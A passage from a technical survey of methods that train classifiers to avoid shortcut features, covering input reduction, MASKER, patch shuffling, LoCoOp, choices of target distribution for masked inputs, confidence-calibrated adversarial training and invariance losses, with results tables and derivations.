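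They tried this on three tasks with two-part inputs, shortening only one part. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and in VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the question in both. In SNLI, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the hypothesis.

Many inputs shrank to one or two words. In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was what Tesla spent the money on. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

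In another example, a paragraph names the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence barely changed.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the reduced inputs lacked evidence by showing crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the full inputs and another saw the reduced ones. The last column of the table shows the result when the test was repeated after the training described below.

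| Task | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, reduced input | Human accuracy, reduced input after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People were much less accurate on four of the five rows, while the model's predictions stayed the same because the reduction was designed to preserve them. On most tasks, workers showed little preference between the reduced inputs and randomly shortened ones of the same length. Carter and colleagues later measured a similar gap for images. When people saw only the 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels that were enough for a network, they were 19.2% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% on whole images.

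Overfitting late in training didn't explain the result, because Feng and colleagues found much the same behaviour in versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the data. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the effect wasn't specific to one network. Both models had probably learned the same associations between single words and labels.

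Their remedy was to reduce every training example and then fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, with the entropy form of the uncertainty objective:

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x) - \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(p(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ runs over the reduced examples. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. These small values probably understate the second term's influence, because each term had its own copy of Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients by their typical size and so largely cancels out a constant weight.

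| Measure | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Average words left before fine-tuning | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Average words left after fine-tuning | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The model now needed more words to keep the same prediction, most clearly on SQuAD. The question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was 0.52. People also found the new reduced inputs easier to answer, except in the SNLI cases where the right answer was "neither".

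As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on inputs with random words deleted to match the lengths of the real method's training examples. This improved neither accuracy nor the number of words left after reduction. The word count is biased towards the real method, because it is measured with the same procedure that produced the training examples. The gains in human accuracy are better evidence, since they show that the remaining words carry more of the question's meaning. However, VQA questions still shrank to fewer than three words on average, and none of these measures tests accuracy on data from a different source.

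### Treating keywords as the shortcut

MASKER, Moon and colleagues' method, picks one list of keywords for the whole dataset, so it needs no search for each example. The list has ten keywords per class on average, chosen by word counts or by attention. The uncertainty objective then keeps the keywords in each document and, with probability 0.9, replaces each of the remaining words with a mask token. A 100-word review with five keywords would keep those five and, on average, nine or ten other words. The loss is KL(*U*, *p*), the form that acts quickly on confident predictions.

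MASKER's other loss, keyword reconstruction, masks keywords instead of the words around them, hiding each keyword with probability 0.5. In a review that praises a monitor with a big screen, the uncertainty objective masks nearly everything except "monitor" and "screen" and trains the model to assign equal probability to every product type. Keyword reconstruction hides those two words and trains the model to recover them.

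Most image work would treat the monitor as the key feature and the rest of the scene as irrelevant. MASKER does the reverse, treating the context as the evidence. This makes sense for an ambiguous keyword such as "apple", but is harder to justify when the keyword is the reason for the label, as "terrible" is in a hostile film review. However, Moon and colleagues found that sentiment words such as "astonishing" influenced the model most after MASKER training, while ordinary training had favoured words tied to one source of reviews, such as "moonlight".

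Moon and colleagues gave both added losses a weight of 0.001 in the experiments on detecting unfamiliar text. In the experiments that measured accuracy on new kinds of text, they gave the uncertainty objective a weight of 0.0001. They also gave the classifier a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so it could reject every class.

In the detection test on Amazon reviews, the model learned a quarter of the 50 product types and had to recognize reviews of the others as unfamiliar. Each loss alone raised the AUROC from 80.6% to about 83% with attention-based keywords. Together they raised it to 85.5%, a gain close to the sum of the two separate gains. Accuracy on the familiar product types was 84.7% without either loss, 85.0% with the uncertainty objective and 85.2% with both.

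The full method also helped models detect text from other datasets. Moon and colleagues trained three language models on newsgroup posts or Amazon reviews and tested each against five other collections. MASKER beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 30 comparisons, by 0.8 to 14 points. With BERT trained on newsgroup posts, the AUROC for detecting film reviews rose from 87.0% to 98.6%. Film reviews contain no mask tokens, so the model had learned more than to be uncertain when many tokens were masked.

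Out-of-distribution accuracy was measured by training BERT to tell positive from negative reviews in one dataset and testing it on another. The datasets were IMDB and SST-2 (film reviews) and Fine Food (food reviews). For a model trained on Fine Food, the full method raised accuracy from 67.6% to 80.0% on SST-2 and from 77.3% to 85.6% on IMDB. Accuracy on Fine Food itself stayed at 96.5%.

The results for each loss used separately are less favorable to the keywords. The table shows accuracy averaged over all six pairs of training and test datasets. Without either loss, the same type of classifier scored 81.3%.

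| Keywords | Uncertainty objective only | Reconstruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 | 84.3 | not tested |
| TF-IDF | 84.2 | 82.9 | not tested |
| Attention | 84.7 | 85.4 | 87.5 |

With the uncertainty objective alone, random keywords did slightly better than keywords chosen by either deliberate method. When the keywords are random, this loss trains the model to be uncertain about documents that have lost nearly all their words. That seems to have been enough to produce the whole gain in accuracy on new datasets, although choosing keywords deliberately did help somewhat in detecting unfamiliar product types. The comparison doesn't show how much of the full method's 87.5% depends on good keywords, because Moon and colleagues combined the losses only with keywords chosen by attention.

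This result differs from the control in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where random deletion had no benefit, but the two studies measured different things. Random masking can teach a model that short fragments are weak evidence without removing the particular words the model depends on, and input reduction is designed to find those words.

### Shuffling patches instead of masking them

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, found a way to apply the uncertainty objective to images without importance masks. They destroyed the overall arrangement of an image and kept its local detail, using one of three operations:

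1. Shuffle: cut the image into squares and put them in random positions.
2. Rotate: turn each square independently by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
3. Infill: replace the squares in the centre with squares from the border.

People can rarely recognize the resulting images, but a vision transformer often can, partly because it also cuts images into squares and the operations leave its own squares intact. One vision transformer was 84.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 57.8% accurate after Qin and colleagues shuffled squares of 32 × 32 pixels. When they shuffled squares of 24 × 24 pixels, which didn't line up with the network's own 16 × 16 grid, it was 32.9% accurate and a similar convolutional network was 9.2% accurate.

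To test whether the surviving features were shortcuts, they trained a transformer only on shuffled images with the original labels. It reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, just 5 points below normal training. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it was 17 points worse. The local features therefore predicted the label well within the training distribution but much less well outside it.

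The uncertainty objective used the uniform distribution as the label for each transformed image, usually with a loss weight of 1.5. The next table shows the effect on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur and other damage, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
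|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| With rotated squares and uniform labels | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| RandAugment | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| RandAugment, with rotated squares and uniform labels | 79.3 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 23.8 |

The uncertainty objective improved results on damaged and artistic images by about a point, with or without RandAugment, which changes training images in ways that should preserve the label, such as small rotations of the whole image. The objective also made the network depend less on texture. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that named either object, the share that named the texture's object fell from 71.7% to 66.5%.

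After this training, the networks' accuracy on the transformed images fell close to chance, as intended. The networks might have identified these images by the seams between the squares, much as they could identify a masked image by its grey patch. But detecting seams alone would not have improved their results on cartoons or the texture test, so the loss must also have changed how they used ordinary images.

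The gains are small, and some depend on the stage of training. With RandAugment and shuffled squares, adding the loss only during fine-tuning raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 55.2% to 55.3%, while adding it during the initial training raised it to 56.2%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, adding the loss during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.6% on ordinary images and from 74.6% to 77.0% on damaged ones. When the initial training used a dataset ten times as large as ImageNet, the loss added 1.2 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.2 on ImageNet-R.

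Adding the transformed images doubles the size of each training batch, so Qin and colleagues also tried doubling the batch size in ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 76.0% on ImageNet and 19.3% on ImageNet-R. This rules out larger batches as a simple explanation, but the control kept the same number of passes through the data and so made only half as many updates. A fairer control would have given uniform labels to images with a harmless change, to test whether losing the images' arrangement mattered.

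### Applying the loss to patches inside a model

More recent work applies the objective inside large pretrained models, which can be made uncertain about part of an image without erasing anything. *LoCoOp* (2023) adapts CLIP to new classes using a few labelled images of each. CLIP produces a vector for each image patch, which can be compared with the text description of each class. LoCoOp treats a patch as irrelevant if the correct class is not among its *K* best matches, and maximizes the entropy of the class probabilities for that patch. This requires no filler and leaves no mask outline in the image.

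However, it again relies on a biased model to produce the mask, which is circular. CLIP associates railway tracks with locomotives, so in a photograph of a locomotive the correct class may well be among the best matches for a patch of track. The method would then count the track as relevant, and the loss would not discourage the classifier from using it as a shortcut.

Unlike the earlier methods, LoCoOp clearly reduces ordinary accuracy when labelled data are plentiful. With 16 images per class, it detected unfamiliar images better than CoOp, the same adaptation without the entropy loss, but classified familiar ones less accurately. *LoCoOp* explains that the loss discourages the use of helpful background clues, such as the grass around a dog. With one image per class, it was more accurate than CoOp, because even a single photograph supplies many background patches to learn from. Researchers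 still use the method for comparison, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used it as the starting point for an AI system that tries to improve on published research.

Newer models still have the fault that Feng and colleagues described. *SPOT-E* (2026) gradually blurred the image region that most affected a vision-language model's uncertainty about its answer. Entropy was low while the region was clear and rose as it became ambiguous, but often fell again once the blur had erased the evidence. The model then answered from its prior expectations or from something else in the picture. A model can therefore seem suitably uncertain under moderate blur and still be confident when the evidence is gone, so both training and testing need inputs with the key features fully removed.

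Ying and colleagues tested the uncertainty objective in visual question answering, both alone and combined with other losses. All these methods assume that a classifier should give every class equal probability when the evidence is missing, which is doubtful if the remaining features legitimately rule some classes out.

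## Which target to aim for when key features are gone

Equal probability for every class is only one possible target for a masked input. Suppose water birds make up 30% of the birds in a collection of photographs, but 80% of the birds photographed over lakes. One photograph shows a gull over a lake, and someone masks the gull. The table shows what the classifier should predict under each target.

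| Target | Probability of "water bird" |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.5 |
| Class frequencies | 0.3 |
| True posterior, given the lake | 0.8 |
| Any class but the true one | 0 |
| Graded target | From 1 down to 0.5 as more of the gull disappears |

### When each target is calibrated

The true posterior is the distribution of labels among inputs with the same remaining features. Predicting it is calibrated and gives the lowest expected cross-entropy, as long as new data resemble the training data. It is also the easiest target to train toward, because ordinary training on masked images with their original labels leads to it.

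Krothapalli and Abbott (2020) point out in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that standard image training already removes key features by accident, because some random crops miss the object. A crop that contains only grass keeps the label "dog", so the classifier learns to predict dogs from grass. Using the true posterior as the target therefore trains the classifier to rely on the shortcut that the uncertainty objective is supposed to remove.

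If the remaining features carry no information about the label, the posterior equals the class frequencies. It equals the uniform distribution only if the classes are also equally common. Neither condition holds in the example, and a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every empty lake is badly calibrated on that collection. The argument for the uniform target is that the link between lakes and water birds may not hold elsewhere.

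### Maximum entropy as protection against the worst case

The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) studies this principle as a game. A decision maker announces a probability for each outcome, then an opponent called Nature picks the true distribution from an allowed set. The decision maker incurs the log loss (cross-entropy). Under suitable conditions, the announcement with the smallest worst-case loss is the allowed distribution with the highest entropy.

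If the true distribution over the *C* classes could be anything, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss. Its loss is log *C* whichever class is true. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below 1/*C*, so its loss exceeds log *C* when that class is the true one.

The result changes when we know something about the remaining features. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the background will match the label between 60% and 90% of the time. The allowed distribution with the highest entropy is 60/40. Assigning probability 0.6 to the class the background indicates gives an expected log loss of at most 0.673 nats, compared with 0.693 for the uniform prediction. The uniform target is the safest choice only if the agreement could plausibly fall to 50% or below.

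### What the background is worth, and what it can cost

Suppose the background agrees with a binary label 80% of the time and the key features are gone. A classifier that gives the background's class a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of

$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 = 0.500$$

in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The uniform prediction costs log 2, or 0.693. If the agreement falls to 20% in new data, the first classifier's loss becomes

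$$-0.2\log 0.8 - 0.8\log 0.2 = 1.332$$

while the uniform prediction still costs 0.693. Using the background therefore saves 0.193 when the correlation holds and loses 0.639 when it reverses. The two predictions cost the same when the agreement is about 66%. Someone who expects either 80% or 20% agreement should use the background only if the chance of 80% is above about 77%.

A stronger correlation in the training data makes the gamble larger. If the classifier has learned to give the background's class a probability *q*, it breaks even with the uniform prediction at an agreement of

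$$a^* = \frac{\log\frac{1}{2(1-q)}}{\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

| Agreement in training (*q*) | Loss if it holds | Loss at 50% agreement | Loss if it reverses | Break-even agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.714 | 0.754 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.916 | 1.332 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 1.524 | 2.849 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 2.308 | 4.559 | 85% |

Compared with a 50/50 prediction, using the background can lower the loss by at most 0.693, because loss can't go below zero, but it can raise the loss without limit. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. If a classifier relies on that rate and agreement falls to 78%, the whole benefit is gone.

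Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove a general version of this asymmetry. Their setting is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, while the applicants change their details to get approved. Income affects repayment. Level of education only predicts it, because both depend on something the bank cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. After the applicants have adapted, the bank's cross-entropy is the sum of three parts, none of them negative:

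- Entropy is the randomness that would remain even if the bank knew the hidden cause.
- Incomplete information error is what the best classifier for the new data still loses because it cannot see the hidden cause.
- Transfer error is the extra loss from using a classifier that was best for the old data.

A classifier that uses only income has no transfer error, because the relation between income and repayment stays the same when applicants change their incomes. Its information error cannot exceed the entropy of the hidden cause. A classifier that also uses education can have a smaller information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an estimated repayment probability of at least 0.99, and applicants can easily change whatever the bank counts as education. They will change it until the bank's estimate for them reaches 0.99. If 30% of them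 then default, the defaults alone add 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.38, to the average loss.

The bird example has the same structure. With the bird gone, a classifier restricted to causal features has nothing left to use, so it predicts the class frequencies, which are uniform here. It loses 0.193 nats of information at 80% agreement and the same amount at 20%, since a reversed background is just as informative to anyone who knows it is reversed. At 20% agreement, the classifier that still predicts 0.8 has a transfer error of 0.832.

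Góis and colleagues also simulated applicants with one causal and one spurious feature. When the spurious feature was much easier to change, a classifier that used both features did far worse than one that used only the causal feature. When the spurious feature was much harder to change, using both was slightly better. The theorem assumes that the bank knows which features are causal. A mask that wrongly marks part of the bird as background would keep the classifier from using information that is safe to use.

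### Any class but the true one

Chang and colleagues chose a different target. They removed the object from each training image, filled the gap and labelled the result "not *y*", where *y* is the original class. They tried three losses on these images:

$$L_1 = -\log(1-p_y), \qquad L_2 = \mathrm{KL}(U, p), \qquad L_3 = \mathrm{KL}(U_{-y}, p)$$

Here $U_{-y}$ gives probability 1/(*C* − 1) to every class except *y*. They had reason to expect $L_2$ to succeed, since the classifier has no class for backgrounds, but they report that it "worked poorly" at removing the unwanted correlations. They also report that $L_1$ did better than $L_3$. They give no figures for this comparison, and used $L_1$ in all their main experiments.

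The next table shows the three losses for a duck photograph with the duck removed, in the three-class example.

| Prediction (duck, gull, sparrow) | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.91 | 1.98 | 3.91 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.62 |

$L_1$ penalizes only the original class, so it doesn't train the classifier to be uncertain. A confident "gull" gets a lower loss than an uncertain answer.

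With two classes the effect is stronger. The probability of "not water bird" is the probability of "land bird", so $L_1$ is ordinary cross-entropy with the opposite label. $L_3$ is then the same loss, because only one other class remains. Suppose 95% of the birds over water are water birds, and *p* is the predicted probability of "water bird" for a lake with the bird removed. The average loss is

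$$-0.95\log(1-p) - 0.05\log p$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.05. The classifier learns that an empty lake means "land bird", with 95% confidence.

More classes soften this effect without removing it. If the background leaves each class *k* with a true probability $\pi_k$, the prediction that minimizes the average of $L_1$ is

$$p_k = 1-(C-1)\,\pi_k$$

as long as no $\pi_k$ is above 1/(*C* − 1). A background that says nothing about the label has $\pi_k$ = 1/*C* for every class, and the best prediction is uniform. In that case $L_1$ and $L_2$ have the same solution. They differ when the background is informative, because $L_1$ then pushes hardest against the classes the background predicts. With nine classes, any class with a true probability above 1/8 should get a prediction of zero.

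This may explain why $L_1$ worked better. A classifier can bring $L_2$ to zero just by detecting the filler. But to bring $L_1$ below its value for the uniform prediction, the classifier has to identify which class was removed, which it can do only from the background. $L_1$ thus directly weakens or reverses the link between background and label.

### Results on reversed and swapped backgrounds

Chang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50. They split the test images into those with the usual background and those with the opposite one. They also tried the sufficiency objective and a penalty on the model's gradients outside the object. In the table, "not *y*" means $L_1$ with the named filler. The figures are averages over three runs.

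| Training | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Not *y*, grey | 96.0 | 81.9 |
| Not *y*, noise | 98.1 | 73.2 |
| Not *y*, shuffled pixels | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Not *y*, tiles of background | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| Not *y*, inpainting | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Sufficiency, noise background | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Not *y* (inpainting) and sufficiency | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Both, with the gradient penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

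The best combination gained 14.5 points on opposite backgrounds and lost 3.6 on usual ones. With noise or shuffled pixels as the filler, "not *y*" training did worse on opposite backgrounds than ordinary training. Both fillers are easy to detect, so the classifier may have learned to give the opposite answer only when it found one of them. Inpainting leaves fewer traces, and it worked best. The results for grey and tiles varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 3.6 points on opposite backgrounds.

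The test with opposite backgrounds favors this loss. Every water bird in it is on land and every land bird is on water, so a classifier that had learned "a lake means a land bird" would get help from the background on every image. Higher accuracy there could therefore mean that the classifier ignores the background or that it uses it in reverse. The other column suggests that the reversal was not complete. A classifier that used the background mainly in reverse should do better on opposite backgrounds than on usual ones, but even the best combination did 4.2 points worse. Images of birds on plain or unrelated backgrounds would have been a cleaner test.

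ImageNet-9 comes closer to such a test. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. Its altered test sets replace each background with one from an image of the same class, a random other class, or the next class in a fixed order.

| Training | Original | Same class | Random class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
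| Not *y*, tiles of background | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Not *y*, inpainting | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Sufficiency, shuffled background | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| Not *y* (inpainting) and sufficiency | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Both, with the gradient penalty | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 55.5 |

The inpainted version again lost accuracy where the background helps and gained it where the background misleads, but the changes were only one to three points. The sufficiency objective improved the results in all four columns. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the extra images of objects, which help the classifier learn more general features. Tiles probably did poorly because the test images also contain tiled backgrounds, and the classifier had learned in training to associate tiles with a missing object.

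"Not *y*" training reduced the dependence on backgrounds more than the sufficiency objective did, although it gained less accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability of the next class rose when a background from that class replaced the original one. The rise was 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.2 with the sufficiency objective, 7.4 with "not *y*" and inpainting, and 6.8 with everything combined.

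The third dataset came from automatic cameras that photograph wild animals at 20 places in the American Southwest. Its 15 classes are very unequal in size, so the measure was AUC (also called AUROC). With ordinary training, the AUC was 82.1 at locations seen in training and 70.2 at new ones. The "not *y*" loss raised the AUC at seen locations with every filler, by up to 4.1 points, but made almost no difference at new ones, where results ranged from 68.9 to 70.8. The gradient penalty alone raised the AUC at new locations to 72.2, and combining it with "not *y*" and tiles raised it to 74.0. Standard deviations of one to three points make the smaller differences unreliable.

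### Why the uniform target helped with visual questions

When Ying and colleagues added only the uncertainty objective, KL(*U*, *p*), out-of-distribution accuracy on questions about computer-generated scenes rose from 36.80% to 38.34%. They didn't test the "not *y*" loss, so no experiment with published figures compares the two targets on the same data. The two studies also differ in several ways that could explain the result.

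One difference between Waterbirds and visual question answering is the shortcut. In Waterbirds it is the background, which stays visible around the masked bird. In visual question answering it is mostly the wording of the question, and Ying and colleagues built their out-of-distribution test by changing how often each type of question appears. When the important objects are hidden, the model still sees the full question and the unimportant parts of the image, so a uniform target directly penalizes answering from the wording.

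The number of classes matters too. Their models choose from a large set of answers shared by all questions, so "any answer but the true one" is a weak requirement. A model can meet it by moving its confidence from "red" to "blue" while still guessing from the question's wording. With two bird classes, the same requirement leaves only the other class.

They also tuned the weight of the uncertainty term, whereas the published loss of Chang and colleagues adds the counterfactual term at full weight. They removed features from a list of detected objects by setting each object's numbers to −1, instead of filling in pixels. A uniform target could fail because the weight is too high or the filler is too easy to detect, even if it would succeed with a better set-up.

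A large answer set creates another problem for the uniform target. If the question is "Is the cube red?", a person who cannot see the cube will still answer yes or no. With 1,000 possible answers, the uniform distribution gives those two a combined probability of 0.002. Its loss on the true answer is log 1,000, or 6.91, compared with 0.69 for an even split between "yes" and "no". The model should use the question's wording to rule out answers like "blue" and "seven", but a uniform target over all the answers trains it not to.

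An alternative is a uniform distribution over the answers the remaining input allows. This target reflects the grammar of the question but not how often each answer occurs. Using the answer frequencies for each question type instead would look better in distribution, but it would restore the shortcut that the out-of-distribution test exposes. The uniform target also requires someone to decide which answers a question allows, which is easy for yes-or-no questions but harder for questions like "What is on the table?"

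### Targets that soften as more is removed

All the targets so far treat the key features as either present or gone. Often they are only partly missing, as when a gull is half hidden behind a rock. A graded target starts at the ordinary label and moves toward a uniform distribution as more of the key features disappear.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, applied this idea to random cropping. They shifted each training image by a random amount, so that part of it left the frame, and set the target probability of the true class by the visible share *v* of the image:

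$$p_{\text{target}} = 1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)(1-v)^k$$

The other classes share the rest equally. The target is the ordinary label at *v* = 1 and uniform at *v* = 0, and the exponent *k* controls the shape of the curve between them. The best results came with *k* = 2, which resembles how people lose accuracy. In an earlier study of human vision with five classes, people remained accurate until about half of an object was covered, then got worse quickly and fell to chance when it was fully covered.

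Graded targets allowed much heavier cropping. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an error rate of 20.80%. Heavy cropping with unchanged labels raised the error by 2.19 points. With softened targets and a lower weight for heavily cropped images, the error fell to 18.31%, compared with 19.47% for label smoothing. Softening the targets alone gave about 2 of the 2.5 points of improvement. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell from 22.62% to 21.66%.

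The networks also became better at recognizing partly hidden objects. When Liu and colleagues combined their method with RandAugment, accuracy on ImageNet test images with 80% of their area covered by a square patch rose from 3.42% to 18.98%. Combining the method with another augmentation method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 4.86% to 1.76%.

The formula counts visible pixels regardless of what they show, so cropping out only sky lowers the target even though the bird is intact, and a crop that keeps only sky may still have a high target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that classes also differ in how much must be visible to identify them, since a few stripes can identify a tiger but a small piece of a cloak could belong to almost any garment. With an importance mask, *v* could instead be the visible share of the key features. The uncertainty objective would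 then be the special case *v* = 0.

Krothapalli and Abbott do use the object's position. They set the target for the true class to the share of the crop that the object's bounding box fills, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes. This differs from basing the target on how much of the object is visible, because a dog that fills 30% of a photograph gets a target of 0.3 even if all of it is visible. For a crop without the object, the formula gives the true class zero and every other class 1/(*C* − 1), which is the target of $L_3$. This is almost uniform with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with two classes it would put all the probability on the wrong one. They suggest mixing in some of the ordinary label when there are few classes.

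Another version used images without any object, labelled with a uniform distribution, for about 15% of the training samples. Krothapalli and Abbott report that, on images with only context, their approach had an average confidence about ten times lower than the baselines. The method needs bounding boxes, which only 38% of the ImageNet training images have.

### Graded targets for adversarial examples

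An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such examples during training and gives them the correct label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, gave them a graded target instead:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_y + (1-\lambda)\,U, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

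Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the ordinary label, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the largest change used in training. With ρ = 10, the paper's choice, the target falls much faster than in Soft Augmentation. The table compares the target probability of the true class when there are ten classes.

| Share of the image hidden, or of the maximum change used | Soft Augmentation | Adversarial examples |
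|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two curves serve different purposes. Hiding part of an image removes evidence, so the target confidence falls as more evidence is lost. For adversarial changes, the uniform target lets the system reject suspicious inputs by their low confidence. This target is not calibrated in any ordinary sense, because the object remains perfectly recognizable to people. Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified normal images would pass. They also expected low confidence to carry over to larger changes and other kinds of attack, since far from the training data, a uniform prediction is a more sensible default than any particular class.

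The softer target also avoids contradictions between training examples. Suppose two inputs with different labels lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training can move each input to the other's position, so the classifier is trained to predict both labels there. Stutz and colleagues prove that even the best classifier must then get the rarer input wrong. With the graded target, the moved example has a uniform target, so the unmoved example determines which class gets the highest probability. By the same reasoning, a uniform target for an image of an empty lake doesn't override what the classifier learns about lakes from other images, while a "not *y*" label does.

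On photographs of house numbers, the graded target did better than adversarial training against every attack tested. For the kind of attack used in training, the error rate among attacked images that passed the threshold was 39.1% with the graded target and 56.0% with adversarial training. For attacks that limit the total change instead of the change to each pixel, the rates were 29.0% and 99.4%. On normal images, before any rejection, the graded target had an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 3.4% for adversarial training and 3.6% for ordinary training.

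The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. Against the attack used in training, the error was 68.4% with the graded target and 62.7% with adversarial training. Against attacks with twice the pixel change, both methods failed more than 90% of the time. But the graded target was much better on inputs that contain no evidence. When Stutz and colleagues adjusted random noise to make the classifier as confident as possible, 75.0% of the resulting images passed the threshold after adversarial training, and none did with the graded target.

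## The invariance objective: keeping predictions stable when irrelevant features change

The invariance objective compares two predictions, so it needs no target distribution. As Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood*, a claim of invariance is incomplete until it specifies which changes are admissible. For a classifier, an importance mask specifies these changes by marking the irrelevant features.

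Researchers train for invariance mainly by comparing predictions on two versions of an input, penalizing the gradient with respect to irrelevant features, or searching for the irrelevant change that raises the loss most.

### Comparing two predictions

The altered image $x'$ keeps the key features and has a new filler everywhere else, like $x_e$ in the sufficiency objective. That objective compares the prediction with the label, while a consistency loss compares it with the prediction on the original image:

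$$L_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x),p(x')\bigr)$$

Let $z_j$ be the scores on the original image and $z'_j$ those on the altered one. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{inv}}}{\partial z'_j} = p_j(x')-p_j(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{inv}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j(x)\left(\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')}-L_{\mathrm{inv}}\right)$$

The first gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy, with the original prediction as the label. The second gradient is often unwanted. Suppose a two-class model gives "water bird" a probability of 0.9 for a gull over a lake and 0.3 for the same gull in front of a forest. The first gradient is −0.6, so training raises the "water bird" score on the forest image. The second is 0.27, so training also lowers the score on the lake image, where the model was right. The task loss acts to raise the lake score, but its gradient has a magnitude of only 0.1.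 Many methods therefore treat *p*(*x*) as a constant and adjust only the prediction on the altered image. However, if the prediction on the original image is wrong, it becomes the target for the altered image until the task loss corrects it.

Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a limit on how far the probabilities can move:

$$\sum_k \bigl|p_k(x)-p_k(x')\bigr| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x),p(x')\bigr)}$$

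Both distributions sum to one, so a single class can account for at most half of the total on the left. With a KL divergence of 0.02, no class probability changes by more than 0.1, and the predicted class stays the same if it led the runner-up by more than 0.2. At a divergence of 2, the limit on each class is 1, which every possible change satisfies.

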